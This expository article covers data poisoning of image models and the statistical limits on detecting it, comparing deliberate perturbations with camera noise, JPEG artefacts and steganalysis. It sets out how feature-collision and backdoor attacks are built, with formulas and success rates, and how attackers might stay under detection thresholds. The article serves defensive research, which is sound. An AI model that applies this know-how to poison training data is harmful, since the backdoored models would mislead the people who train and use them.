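# Detecting poisoned and adversarially perturbed images in training sets that already contain noise

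## How training images are poisoned and what a network's features are

Data poisoning means adding or altering training data so that the model trained on it behaves as an attacker wants. For image models, the alteration is often a *perturbation*, a deliberate change to an image's pixels that is small enough for people to miss. Anyone who trains on images they did not make would like to find the altered ones before training starts. This is hard because clean images already vary a lot. Cameras add noise, websites compress and resize uploads, and two photographs of frogs may have very little in common. A detector has to distinguish deliberate changes from this *natural variation* without discarding too many clean images.

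Checking images by hand is rarely practical. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) points to Open Images, a collection of about 9 million pictures scraped from sources that are often unknown. It also cites a survey of 28 organisations that feared poisoning more than other attacks on machine learning. An attacker needs no access to the trainer's computers. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that someone could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of some 400 million captioned images on the web, by buying expired web domains. That share is about 40,000 images. Documented attacks are still few. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists cases involving a chatbot, a spam filter and a malware-scanning service,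 none of which used images.

### From pixels to features

To a computer an image is a list of numbers. A colour image 32 pixels on a side has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 of them, each between 0 and 255. A neural network passes this list through a series of layers. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, write the step at layer *i* as

a_i = φ(W_i · a_(i−1) + b_i)

where a_0 is the image itself, the weights W_i and offsets b_i are numbers that training adjusts, and φ is a simple non-linear function, such as one that turns negative values into zero. The last layer converts its input into one probability per class, and the class with the highest probability is the network's answer.

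The list of numbers that reaches that last layer is the image's *feature vector*, and the space of all such lists is the *feature space*. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) uses InceptionV3, a common image-recognition network whose feature vectors have 2,048 numbers. Only one simple step separates the feature vector from the network's answer, so images close together in feature space usually get the same answer.

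A toy network with three features illustrates distance in feature space. Suppose it gives one frog the vector (4, 1, 0), another frog (3, 1, 2), and an airplane (0, 5, 1). The frogs are √(1² + 0² + 2²) ≈ 2.2 apart, while the first frog and the airplane are √(4² + 4² + 1²) ≈ 5.7 apart. If the last layer classifies an image as a frog whenever the first number is larger than the second, and as an airplane otherwise, it gets all three right. Suppose someone then alters the first frog's pixels very slightly, and its vector moves to (0.5, 4.5, 1). This movement, called the *feature-space change*, covers a distance of 5.0 and leaves the frog 0.7 from the airplane. The network now classifies the image as an airplane, although a person still sees the same frog.

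### Perturbation budgets

A slight change can have such a large effect because the attacker computes which direction to move each pixel value to push the features the desired way, then moves all the values at once. A *perturbation budget* caps the size of each move. With a budget of 8 out of 255, a pixel value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) follows earlier research in treating changes within this budget as imperceptible, and Schwarzschild and colleagues adopted it as the standard for their benchmark. Han and colleagues also tested budgets of 16 and 22.

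Changes described as "imperceptible" can be plainly visible. Schwarzschild and colleagues examined attacks whose inventors had described the poisons as natural-looking, and found a cat distorted beyond recognition and an airplane covered in heavy grain. The attack that produced the cat had no hard limit on how much it could change an image, and the one that produced the airplane allowed changes of 25.5 levels.

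In an *evasion attack*, the attacker alters a picture that a trained model is about to classify. Researchers call the altered picture an *adversarial example*. In a *poisoning attack*, the attacker puts altered pictures into the training set. Shafahi and colleagues point out that poisoning can reach targets that evasion cannot. For example, a retailer who wants a rival's emails to land in the spam folder cannot edit those emails, but may well be able to add examples to the filter's training data. The two techniques overlap, because the poisons that Shafahi and colleagues make are themselves adversarial examples for the network before retraining.

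### What poisoners want

A *backdoor* is a learned response that appears only when a chosen pattern, the *trigger*, is present. In the best-known case, Gu and colleagues trained a street-sign classifier that labeled a stop sign as a speed-limit sign if the stop sign had a particular sticker on it, such as a yellow Post-it note. The classifier's accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than 1%, so a routine test would not have revealed the backdoor.

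*Targeted misclassification* works without a trigger. The attacker chooses one image in advance, such as a photograph of a certain person, and wants the trained model to give that image a particular wrong label but classify all other images as usual.

Some people perturb images to make them useless for training. Huang and colleagues computed perturbations that bring a network's error on each training image close to zero, which leaves training with almost nothing to correct. They altered all 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, within the budget of 8. A standard network trained on the altered images scored 19.93% on clean test images, compared with 94.77% when trained on the originals and 10% for random guessing.

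An attack on an image generator may aim to shift a concept, so that a prompt for one thing produces another. *Nightshade* (2023) introduced such an attack on individual prompts, and the related tool Glaze interferes with the imitation of an artist's style. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Protective Perturbations against Unauthorized Data Usage in Diffusion-based Image Generation*, call the owner of the images the defender and the person who trains on them without permission the attacker. In most of the poisoning literature, the attacker is instead whoever altered the images, whether or not they had a good reason.

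How easily a trainer notices the damage depends on the attacker's aim. Vassilev and colleagues observe that an attack that ruins the whole model shows up in ordinary accuracy figures, but they call targeted attacks "notoriously challenging to defend against".

### Wrong labels and clean labels

The crudest poisons carry a wrong label that anyone who looks at the image can spot, such as a stop sign labelled as a speed limit sign. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports that inspecting 300 images flagged by a simple detection method revealed about 20 mislabelled poisons, and argues that a stealthy attacker therefore has to keep the labels correct. A *clean-label poison* is an image whose label or caption is correct to a human reader. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) lists several automatic checks that expose wrong labels and rates clean-label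 poisons as far harder to detect. People also struggle to detect them. In an experiment that Han and colleagues cite, 48 professional annotators inspected images produced by 16 attacks and missed over 86% of the poisons that had perturbed features and unchanged labels.

Poisoning is harder when the attacker keeps the labels correct, because a network that can recognise a frog by its shape gains little from also learning a faint trigger. According to *Checkerboard* (2026), a fixed trigger can overcome this only if it shifts the features of the poisoned images distinctly and consistently enough to stand out against the normal content of their class. A shift that is regular enough for a network to learn may also be regular enough for a defender to find with a statistical method.

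### Feature collision

Shafahi and colleagues showed in 2018 how to poison a network with clean labels and no trigger. Their attacker starts from two images. The *target* t is the image that the model should get wrong, say an airplane. The *base* b comes from the class that the model should mistake it for, say frogs. Writing f(x) for the feature vector of image x, the attacker searches for the image x that minimises

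‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

The first term favors features close to the target's, the second favors pixels close to the base's, and β sets the balance between them. The search alternates between moving the features closer to the airplane's and moving the pixels back towards the frog's. In the main experiment, it stopped once the two feature vectors were less than 3 units apart or after 1,000 rounds. Shafahi and colleagues chose 3 because it was the smallest distance between any two of their training images, so a poison that met this threshold was at least as close to its target as any two clean images were to each other.

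The result resembles the altered frog in the toy example, at (0.5, 4.5, 1). A human labeller correctly calls it a frog. Training must now make the network classify a point among the airplanes as a frog, and the last layer can do this by rotating the boundary between the classes until the point is on the frog side. The target airplane, 0.7 units away, is likely to end up on that side too, because it is not in the training set and training therefore does not penalize the network for misclassifying it. *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) describes a version in which many poison frogs surround the airplane and together cause the network to classify it as a frog.

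In the first test, Shafahi and colleagues retrained only the last layer of InceptionV3, a common shortcut known as transfer learning. The network learned to tell dogs from fish, with 900 training images of each. They ran 1,099 trials, each with a different target and a single poison, and the attack succeeded in every one. Accuracy on other images fell by 0.2 percentage points on average. The attack still succeeded every time with a budget of only 2 out of 255. The researchers acknowledge that the set-up made the attack easier, because the layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 images to fit, so it could fit practically any labelling.

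When every layer is retrained, a single poisoned image fails because the early layers adjust and its features become similar again to those of the other frog images. To prevent this, Shafahi and colleagues used about 50 poisoned images made from different base images, each overlaid with the target image at 30% opacity. This raised the attack's success rate to about 60% on a task with birds and dogs.

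Feature collision proved less reliable in later tests. Schwarzschild and colleagues rebuilt one of the original experiments and got 92% success, but this fell to 51% when they added random flips and crops, which most people use in training. In their standard benchmark, the method succeeded in 22% of transfer-learning trials and 1.33% of trials with a network trained from scratch. Han and colleagues measured success rates of 15–35%, depending on the budget. Feature collision is now useful mainly as a clear illustration of the mechanism, because its successors are much stronger. In the tests by Han and colleagues, Bullseye Polytope, which places the target at the centre of a ring of poisons in feature space, succeeded in 95–100% of trials. Gradient matching, whose poisons push the network's weights in the same direction as a mislabelled target would, succeeded in 75–100%.

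### Measuring a detector

Take a training set of 1,000 images, 20 of them poisoned, and a detector that flags 65.

| | Poisoned | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The *detection rate* is the share of poisoned images that the detector flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The *false positive rate* is the share of clean images that it flags, here 49 of 980, or 5%. *Precision* is the share of flagged images that are poisoned. It is only 16 of 65, or about 25%, even though the other two rates look good.

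The *attack success rate* is not in the table because measuring it requires removing the 65 flagged images, training a model on the other 935, and counting how often the model gives the response the attacker wanted. For a backdoor, the rate is the share of test images carrying the trigger that produce this response. A targeted attack has only one image to test, so researchers repeat the whole attack and report the share of trials that succeed. Han and colleagues ran 20 trials per setting, so one more or one fewer success changes their figure by 5 percentage points.

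Average success rates also hide wide variation between targets. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran gradient matching against 100 airplane images, trying to get each one classified as each of the nine other CIFAR-10 classes. The average success rate was 78.94%, but the attack succeeded in every trial for 58.67% of the image-class pairs and in less than 40% of trials for 17.44% of them.

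### Three questions

A defender may want to know whether a dataset is poisoned, which images are poisoned, or whether removing the flagged images stops the attack. It is easy to mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another.

A trainer can sometimes tell that a dataset is poisoned without being able to identify a single bad image, as when accuracy collapses for no other apparent reason. Targeted attacks give no such warning. Xu and colleagues even say that these attacks leave no trace in the data distribution, and recommend working out in advance which test images are most vulnerable and protecting those. Vassilev and colleagues describe *poison forensics*, in which investigators start with an attack discovered after the model is in use and link it to the training images responsible.

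A defence can also stop an attack while missing most of the poisons, as Han and colleagues found on CIFAR-10. They planted 500 gradient-matching poisons with a budget of 16 and tried EPIC, a defence that drops images that affect training differently from the rest. EPIC discarded about 20,000 of the 50,000 images, but only about 60 of those were poisons. Discarding the same number at random would have caught about 200. Even so, the attack success rate fell from 95% to 5%. With a budget of 8, a defence that compares each image's label with those of its neighbours in feature space found about 19 of the 500 poisons, and the success rate fell from 75% to 10%.

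These drops need some caution. The neighbour-based defence removed only about 205 images in all, which should hardly affect accuracy, but accuracy fell from 95% to 90%. The training runs with and without a defence may have differed in some other way, which could explain part of the fall in attack success. A test of Bullseye Polytope on Tiny ImageNet, a set of 100,000 images in 200 classes, does not have this problem. Han and colleagues' own detector removed 126 of 250 poisons, accuracy did not change, and attack success fell from 30% to 10%. They infer that the attack needs a large enough share of its poisons to survive, which is plausible, although the difference amounts to four trials out of 20.

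An attack that needs only one poisoned image can succeed if the detector misses that image. In the dog-and-fish experiment, a detector that caught 95% of poisoned images would still have let the attack through about one time in twenty.

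## Natural image noise compared with a deliberate perturbation

There is a simple argument that nobody can detect a small perturbation in a single image:

1. Every image carries noise.
2. The perturbation is no larger than that noise.
3. Nobody can tell a change from noise that is at least as large.

The first premise is true. The second is true of a dim phone photo but not of a sharp, well-lit one. The third is false as stated because size is the wrong thing to compare. A weaker version still holds, because the mathematics that refutes the original assumes a detector with more information than real ones have.

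### Where the noise comes from

Light arrives as photons, and the number that land on a pixel during an exposure varies by chance. This variation is called *shot noise*, and even a perfect sensor would have it. Its standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance of a value from the average, equals the square root of the average count, as *Impact of Power Supply Noise on Image Sensor Performance in Automotive Applications* (2020) explains. A pixel that collects 10,000 photons on average is typically off by 100, or 1%, while one that collects 100 on average is typically off by 10, or 10%. This is why pictures taken in poor light look grainy.

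Real sensors add more noise. *Accurate smartphone camera simulation using 3D scenes* (2022) lists *read noise*, which comes from the circuits that read out each pixel's value, and noise from resetting the pixels and from current that leaks even in the dark. These errors change with every shot. Pixels also differ slightly in sensitivity, and these differences stay fixed between shots. The camera then rounds each value to a whole number. *Physics-based Noise Modeling for Extreme Low-light Photography* (2021) treats the rounding error as uniformly distributed within half a step either way, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.3 levels on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

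Plötz and Roth (2017), in *Benchmarking Denoising Algorithms with Real Photographs*, measured the total. They photographed 50 scenes with four cameras, one of them a smartphone, and took each scene twice: once at the camera's lowest sensitivity setting, which gives an almost noise-free picture, and once at a higher setting with a shorter exposure. After correcting for camera shake and shifts in lighting, they took what remained of the difference as noise. It averaged 2.74 levels in the sensor's raw readings. They model the variance (the square of the standard deviation) as

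σ² = β₁y + β₂

where y is the brightness from 0 to 1, the first term is shot noise and the second covers everything that does not depend on brightness. For a Sony A7R at its lowest sensitivity, β₁ is about 0.00002 and β₂ is negligible. At half brightness σ is then 0.0032, or 0.8 levels.

Training images, however, are usually processed pictures rather than raw sensor readings. Each pixel on the sensor measures only red, green or blue through a filter, so software estimates the other two colours from neighbouring pixels. This step, *demosaicing*, spreads one pixel's error to its neighbours, so the noise is no longer independent between pixels. The camera then corrects the colours and brightens dark tones, which magnifies the noise in them. When Plötz and Roth simulated this processing, the noise in the finished pictures was about 8.1 levels, three times the raw figure. Ranjbar Alvar and Bajić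 (2022), in *Practical Noise Simulation for RGB Images*, fitted the same kind of model to finished smartphone pictures. Their parameters for an example image give noise of 5 levels for green, 8 for blue and 14 for red at half brightness.

Most pictures then become JPEG files. JPEG divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of 64 wave patterns, and rounds the amount of each pattern to a multiple of a step size. This rounding is called *quantisation*, and bigger steps make smaller files. *CAS-CNN* (2016) reports the resulting brightness error in 29 test images, which converts from decibels to 3.7 levels at quality 80 and 8.0 at quality 20. A picture from the web may have been compressed several times, because cameras, editing programs and social media sites all compress with their own settings (*Training CNNs in Presence of JPEG Compression*, 2020).

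Even opening and resizing a file adds variation. *SysNoise* (2023) found that four common JPEG decoders produce different pixel values from the same file, and that the results of 11 resizing methods differ mostly along edges. A standard network trained with one decoder and one resizing method lost about 1 percentage point of accuracy on average when the decoder changed, and 0.75 when the resizing method changed. Resizing can also remove noise. Shrinking an image by averaging blocks of 4 by 4 pixels reduces independent noise with a typical size of 8 levels to 2, because averaging 16 independent errors divides their typical size by √16. If the program instead keeps one pixel from each block, the noise stays at 8.

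### Is the perturbation smaller than the noise?

| Change | Typical size in levels (of 255) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Camera noise, lowest sensitivity, half brightness, raw | 0.8 | Plötz and Roth |
| Camera noise, higher sensitivity, raw | 2.7 | Plötz and Roth |
| The same after processing | 8.1 | Plötz and Roth |
| Smartphone noise, one example, half brightness | 5 to 14 | Ranjbar Alvar and Bajić |
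| JPEG at quality 80, 60, 40, 20 | 3.7, 5.1, 6.2, 8.0 | *CAS-CNN* |
| Common perturbation budgets | at most 2, 8 or 16 | |

The budgets are caps and the other figures are typical sizes, but they can be compared because an attacker who moves every value by the full 8 levels makes a change whose typical size is also 8. That is about the same as the noise in a processed high-sensitivity photo or the error from heavy JPEG compression, and ten times the raw noise of the Sony at its lowest setting. Even if processing tripled the Sony's noise, it would stay below 2.5 levels. A budget of 2 is smaller than the error from fairly gentle compression, and it was enough for the dog-and-fish attack described earlier. An attacker who can choose noisy pictures or small budgets can therefore satisfy the second premise.

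Noise already in an image hides a deliberate perturbation less well than the size of the noise suggests. When heavy JPEG compression changes an image by 8 levels, it does so mostly by removing fine detail, which leaves the image smooth. A fine grain of plus or minus 8 levels added afterward stands out, even though the compression changed the image just as much.

### The projection example

A change to a photo can be smaller than the photo's noise and still be easy to detect if the pixels all change according to a common rule. For example, suppose someone rounds every pixel value to an even number. No value moves by more than one level, which is less than the noise in almost any photo, but anyone who checks for odd values will find none.

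A perturbation no larger than the noise in each pixel can still be detected across the whole image if its pattern is known. A colour image 224 pixels on a side, a common input size for networks, has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Suppose each value carries independent noise of standard deviation s, and an attacker adds either +s or −s to each. A detector that is given the attacker's pattern of signs can multiply the change in each value by the matching +1 or −1 and add up the results. The perturbation contributes +s every time, for a total of 150,528s. The noise contributes positive and negative amounts that mostly cancel, leaving a total of about √150,528 × s, or 388s, so the perturbation's total is about 388 times larger.

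In geometrical terms, the detector projects the change onto a direction u, a list of 150,528 numbers whose squares sum to 1. If n is the noise, its component along u is

u₁n₁ + u₂n₂ + … + u_d n_d, with variance s²(u₁² + … + u_d²) = s²

so noise has a component of about s along any direction fixed in advance. The perturbation has length √(150,528 × s²) = 388s, all of it along its own direction. The noise is just as long, but it is spread over 150,528 directions.

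With s = 8, a typical noise component is 8 and the perturbation has a length of about 3,100, so the detector almost never makes a mistake. It would still do well if only 1% of the values changed by a single level, because that perturbation would have a length of √1,505 ≈ 39, nearly five times the typical noise component.

### Why networks react to the perturbation and not to the noise

For small changes, a feature is roughly a weighted sum of the pixel changes, so the same arithmetic applies. Random noise of size s moves the feature by about s times the Euclidean norm of the weights. An attacker who changes each pixel by s, with the same sign as its weight, makes every term in the sum positive. This moves the feature 388 times as far as the random noise does if all the weights are equally large, and about 310 times as far if they follow a bell curve.

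In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) compared the shortest perturbation that changes a classifier's answer with the shortest one that does so in a random direction. They proved that for an image with d values, the random one has to be about √d times longer, provided the boundary between the classes is not too curved. If an attacker can use only m random directions out of d, the factor falls to √(d/m). They tested this prediction on 1,000 images for each of four combinations of network and dataset, with m as low as 1% of d, and the average was within 10% of the prediction every time.

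An attacker confined to 1% of the directions needs a perturbation only ten times as long as the shortest possible one. Fawzi and colleagues note that this may still be too faint to see. This makes detection harder, because the attacker can avoid 99% of the available directions, perhaps the ones the detector checks, and still have an effective attack.

Ordinary degradation affects a network's output far less than a deliberate perturbation does. *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks* (2016) found that accuracy barely fell as JPEG quality dropped from 100 to 20, even though the pixel error at quality 20 is around 8 levels. The dog-and-fish attack, with a quarter of that error, moved an image's features close to those of an image from the other class. This contrast is the main reason to look for perturbations in feature space, where they are large, rather than in small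 pixel differences.

### When the detector does not know the direction

A real detector lacks the attacker's sign pattern. If it tries every possible sign pattern on a clean image, it will find one that exactly matches the signs of the noise, and the noise will score about 310s along that direction. This is nearly as high as the perturbation's 388s, so searching over all directions is useless.

A shorter list of candidates would work much better. Among a million directions chosen in advance, the largest noise component is only about 5s. The candidates can also be inexact, because a guess that overlaps with the true direction by 5% still picks up 0.05 × 388s ≈ 19s of the perturbation. Attackers usually compute perturbations by published methods from networks that anyone can download, so a defender may be able to guess that well. A perturbation computed from an unknown network towards an unknown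 target is harder to guess.

The detector could also ignore direction and measure the total amount of noise. If the noise followed a bell curve of known strength, a perturbation an eighth as large as the noise would be detectable in a 224×224-pixel image, because random fluctuations average out over so many values. But such a perturbation raises the noise level by less than 1%. Plötz and Roth could calibrate their cameras to about 0.3% with a colour chart in a laboratory, but nobody knows the noise level of a picture from the web nearly that precisely.

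### Hidden messages

People who hide messages in images face much the same problem as poisoners. *Steganography* is hiding a message so that nobody suspects it exists, and *steganalysis* is detecting such messages. In the standard example, two prisoners, Alice and Bob, may write to each other as long as the warden, Eve, sees nothing suspicious. *Detection based Defense against Adversarial Examples from the Steganalysis Point of View* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) quotes an earlier description of adversarial attacks as "a sort of accidental steganography".

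Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, gave the story a precise form. Let P_C(x) be the probability that an innocent Alice sends the image x, and P_S(x) the probability that she sends it when she is hiding a message. The difference between the two distributions is their *relative entropy*, in bits:

D = Σ P_C(x) log₂ [P_C(x) / P_S(x)]

If D is zero, the distributions are identical and Eve can only guess. Cachin calls such a system perfectly secure. If D is positive and Eve must never accuse an innocent Alice, she misses at least a fraction 2^(−D) of the messages, which is 93% for D = 0.1. D adds up over independent images, so for 100 of them it is 10 and the minimum miss rate falls to about one in a thousand.

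This definition does not depend on the size of the change. To be undetectable, altered images must follow the same distribution as unaltered ones, which is a much stricter requirement than keeping the change below the noise. Cachin also warns against trusting the model too far. An encrypted message that looks like random bits is perfectly secure if innocent prisoners send random bits, but no warden would allow that. Security therefore depends on how well the assumed distribution describes real images, and *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* observes that neither side knows this perfectly.

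A poisoner could avoid modelling images at all by selecting from genuine ones. Ker (2010), in *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*, describes senders who keep sampling genuine images until some happen to carry the message, which limits them to a very short message. A poisoner could similarly photograph a frog 1,000 times and keep the photo whose noise pushes its features furthest in the desired direction. The best of 1,000 would have a component of about 3.2s in that direction. Even a detector that knew the direction would find a score that high in roughly one clean photo in a thousand. But 3.2s is less than 1% of the 388s available from an ordinary perturbation.

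Under Ker's *square root law*, when the match is imperfect, the amount that someone can safely hide grows only with the square root of the number of pixels. In the simplest version, each of 10,000 pixels is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so Eve expects 5,000 ones, with a standard deviation of 50. If Alice uses 1,000 pixels for her message and each of these is a one with probability 0.7, the count rises by about 200, or four standard deviations, and Eve notices. With a million pixels, the standard deviation is 500, so Alice can use 10,000 pixels before the rise reaches four standard deviations. The image has 100 times as many pixels, but she can use only ten times as many, so the share she can use falls from 10% to 1%.

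*The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008) tested four steganalysis methods on images and found close agreement with the law. The law does not give a usable limit for a particular image because, as *A study on the invariance in security whatever the dimension of images* (2023) notes, a smooth image can hide much less than a textured one. The law is also not universal, since *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) points to models in which the amount of data that can be hidden safely grows in proportion to the number of pixels.

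The square root law works against an attacker who perturbs images. A typical perturbation changes nearly every value in the image, and its budget stays the same however large the image is. Ker notes that when the hidden share is fixed in this way, the chance of missing it falls exponentially as the data grow. He also found that the law requires a secret key at least proportional to the length of the message. A poisoner who runs a public method on a public network has few secrets of this kind.

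Alice can also spread a message over many images so that each one changes very little. Eve can then pool the weak evidence from all of them. Ker reports a square root law for this case too, but in 2010 he knew of no good general way for Eve to combine the evidence.

### Image content is not independent noise

The projection example also assumes that the detector can subtract the clean image. But the detector has only the altered image, in which fur, leaves and shadows cause far larger differences between pixels than the perturbation does. Steganalysis works without the clean image by predicting each pixel from its neighbours and examining the error. In a patch of clear sky, neighbouring values may differ by only one or two levels. Randomly adding or subtracting 8 at each pixel makes about half of the neighbouring pairs differ by roughly 16, which is easy to detect. In fur, neighbouring values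 may already differ by 16, so the same change is harder to detect.

Liu and colleagues used such errors to detect adversarial examples. Their simpler method takes the differences between neighbouring pixels and records how often each small difference follows each pair of earlier ones, which gives 686 numbers per image. The more elaborate method uses 45 predictors and produces 34,671 numbers. A set of simple classifiers then learns to separate clean from altered images. The researchers tested this on 40,000 photos from ImageNet, a standard collection, and the adversarial versions of those photos.

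With a budget of 2, the simpler method detected 94% of images altered by a basic one-step attack and wrongly flagged 5% of clean ones. Against an attack that searches for the smallest effective change, it detected only 68% and wrongly flagged 30% of clean images. Liu and colleagues then used the network itself to estimate which pixels an attacker would most want to change, and gave those pixels more weight. This raised the simpler method's detection rate to 83% and cut its false positive rate to 20%. With the same weighting, the elaborate method detected 93% of altered images and wrongly flagged 8% of clean ones. As in the projection example, even a rough estimate of where the perturbation lies makes it much easier to detect.

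These results disprove the claim that small perturbations are undetectable, but the test conditions favoured the detectors. Each detector had trained on the attack it was tested against, and the researchers left open how an attacker might adapt. They also report that the method works less well on CIFAR-10 because the images are too small. This is consistent with the calculation above, since a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 values and the perturbation's advantage over noise is therefore at most √3,072 ≈ 55, rather than 388. Many poisoning experiments use CIFAR-10, so a failure to detect perturbations there may be weak evidence that detection would fail on larger images.

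### Recompression

Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) found in *Fake or JPEG?* that detectors of AI-generated images had partly learned to recognise JPEG compression and image size. A perturbation detector could also learn to recognise compression instead of the perturbation if its clean examples were JPEGs from the web and its perturbed ones came straight from the attacker's program. Liu and colleagues do not describe recompressing either set, so differences in compression may account for some of their success.

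Recompression also alters the perturbation. Suppose a block of pixels contains 3 units of some wave pattern, the perturbation adds 8, and JPEG rounds to the nearest multiple of 40. Both 3 and 11 become 0, so the perturbation vanishes. If the block contained 15 units, the clean value would still become 0, but the altered value of 23 would become 40, making the perturbation five times larger. The recompressed perturbation no longer matches the pattern that the attacker computed, or the patterns that a detector learned from uncompressed examples.

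An adversarial attack can survive considerable image compression. *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) compressed adversarial versions of 1,000 ImageNet images and measured how often a network classified them correctly. For an attack with a budget of 15, compression that changed the images by about 7 levels left accuracy at 3%. Accuracy recovered to 45% at 14 levels but fell to 39% at 18.

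## What a statistical test can and cannot detect

A detector measures some property of an image and decides whether the value is more typical of clean images or poisoned ones. The more the distributions of that value for clean and poisoned images overlap, the less accurately even the best detector using that measurement can tell them apart.

### The best test for one image

Suppose a detector gives every image a score from 1 to 4, and the scores have these frequencies:

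| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Poisoned images | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Poisoned ÷ clean | 0.25 | 0.67 | 1.5 | 4 |

The bottom row is the *likelihood ratio*. If the detector flags only images that score 4, it has a detection rate of 40% and a false positive rate of 10%. The *Neyman–Pearson lemma*, proved in 1933, states that no other rule with the same false positive rate has a higher detection rate. Flagging images that score 4 adds four percentage points of detection for each percentage point of false positives. Flagging images with any other score adds at most 1.5, so replacing some of the 4s with other images at the same false positive rate would lower the detection rate. The best rule for any false positive rate is therefore to flag the images with the highest likelihood ratios first.

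Flagging both 3 and 4 raises the detection rate to 70% and the false positive rate to 30%. The gap of 40 points is the largest possible, because 3 and 4 are the only scores that are more common among poisoned images. This largest gap is the *total variation distance* between the two distributions:

TV(P, Q) = max over A of |Q(A) − P(A)| = ½ Σ |Q(x) − P(x)|

P is the clean distribution, Q is the poisoned one, and A is any set of values that a detector might flag. The detection rate is Q(A) and the false positive rate is P(A), so their difference cannot exceed the total variation distance, TV(P, Q). A detector with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false positive rate is therefore possible only if this distance is at least 0.85. Processing the scores further cannot raise this limit, because the result is still a rule for flagging some of the values.

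For a score that follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1, a shift of μ gives a total variation distance of 2Φ(μ/2) − 1, where Φ(z) is the share of the unshifted, zero-mean curve below z. A shift of 1 gives 0.38, and a shift of 3 gives 0.87.

### What a set of images adds

A trainer who has thousands of images can combine weak evidence from all of them. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, apply the same reasoning to a whole training set. They suppose that an attacker either does nothing or replaces each of N images with probability p, and that both cases are equally likely. A detector that knows the clean distribution P₀ and the poisoned distribution P_b exactly is then wrong with a probability of at least

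½ − ½ pN · TV(P₀, P_b)

If p is 1% and the distance for one image is 0.1, a detector with 100 images is wrong at least 45% of the time, which is at best slightly better than a coin toss. With 1,000 images this lower bound falls to zero, so it no longer rules out a perfect detector, but it doesn't show that one exists.

Averaging scores over many images can reveal a change that is hard to detect in a single image. Suppose an attacker shifts the scores of 10% of 5,000 images by half a standard deviation. The total variation distance between the score distributions of a clean image and a shifted one is only 0.20. But the average of all the scores moves by 0.05 standard deviations, while chance typically moves it by 1/√5,000 ≈ 0.014, so the shift is clearly detectable in the full set. To use this test, the trainer has to know the average for clean images and which direction in feature space to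 measure along, and usually knows neither.

### The covariance threshold

A trainer who does not know the direction can look for one along which the features vary too much. The *covariance matrix* Σ of d features is a d × d table that gives the variance along every direction: for a direction w of length 1, it is wᵀΣw. Suppose clean feature vectors have a variance of 1 in every direction, and the attacker shifts a fraction p of them by the same vector u. Each vector is then z + bu, where z is natural variation and b is 1 for a poisoned image and 0 for a clean one. The variance of b is p(1 − p), so

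Σ = I + p(1 − p)uuᵀ

where I is the covariance matrix of the clean vectors. The variance is now 1 + p(1 − p)|u|² along u and still 1 at right angles to it. The direction of greatest variance, or *top direction*, is the direction of the poison, which is why several detectors of poisoned groups start from the covariance.

The trainer can only estimate Σ from n images, and chance makes some directions look more variable than they are. With clean data, the estimated variances run from (1 − √(d/n))² to (1 + √(d/n))². For 512 features and 5,000 images, √(d/n) is 0.32, so they run from 0.46 to 1.74 even though every true variance is 1. The poison stands out from this range only if

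p(1 − p)|u|² > √(d/n)

This is the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché threshold. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, found the abrupt change for data made of complex numbers. Feldman, Misiakiewicz and Romanov (2024), in *Sparse PCA*, set out the version for ordinary numbers. With s = p(1 − p)|u|² and c = d/n, the largest estimated variance above the threshold is close to (1 + s)(1 + c/s), and the squared overlap between the estimated top direction and the true one is close to

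(1 − c/s²) / (1 + c/s)

An overlap of 1 means the directions coincide, and 0 means they are at right angles. Below the threshold, the largest variance is the same as for clean data and the overlap is close to 0, so the top direction contains no information about the poison. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) illustrates both cases with 500 features and 1,000 samples, for which the threshold is 0.71. For a signal of 1.5, the formula gives a largest variance of 3.33, which is above the 2.91 that chance can produce, but a signal of 0.5 is too weak to raise the variance above that level.

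With 512 features and 5,000 images, p(1 − p)|u|² must exceed 0.32. If 1% of the images are poisoned, |u|² must exceed 0.32/0.0099 ≈ 32.3, a shift of about 5.7. If 10% are poisoned, it must exceed 0.32/0.09 ≈ 3.6, a shift of about 1.9. The last column below gives the share of clean images that a detector given the poison's direction would flag while catching 90% of the poisoned images at that shift.

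| Share poisoned | Poisoned images | Shift needed | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 5.7 | about 5 in a million |
| 5% | 250 | 2.6 | 9% |
| 10% | 500 | 1.9 | 27% |
| 20% | 1,000 | 1.4 | 45% |

When 10% of the images are poisoned, the trainer can detect that the set is poisoned even when the shift is too small to reliably identify which images are. A shift a little above 1.9 is detectable in the covariance, but at that shift, removing 90% of the poisoned images would also remove about 27% of the clean ones.

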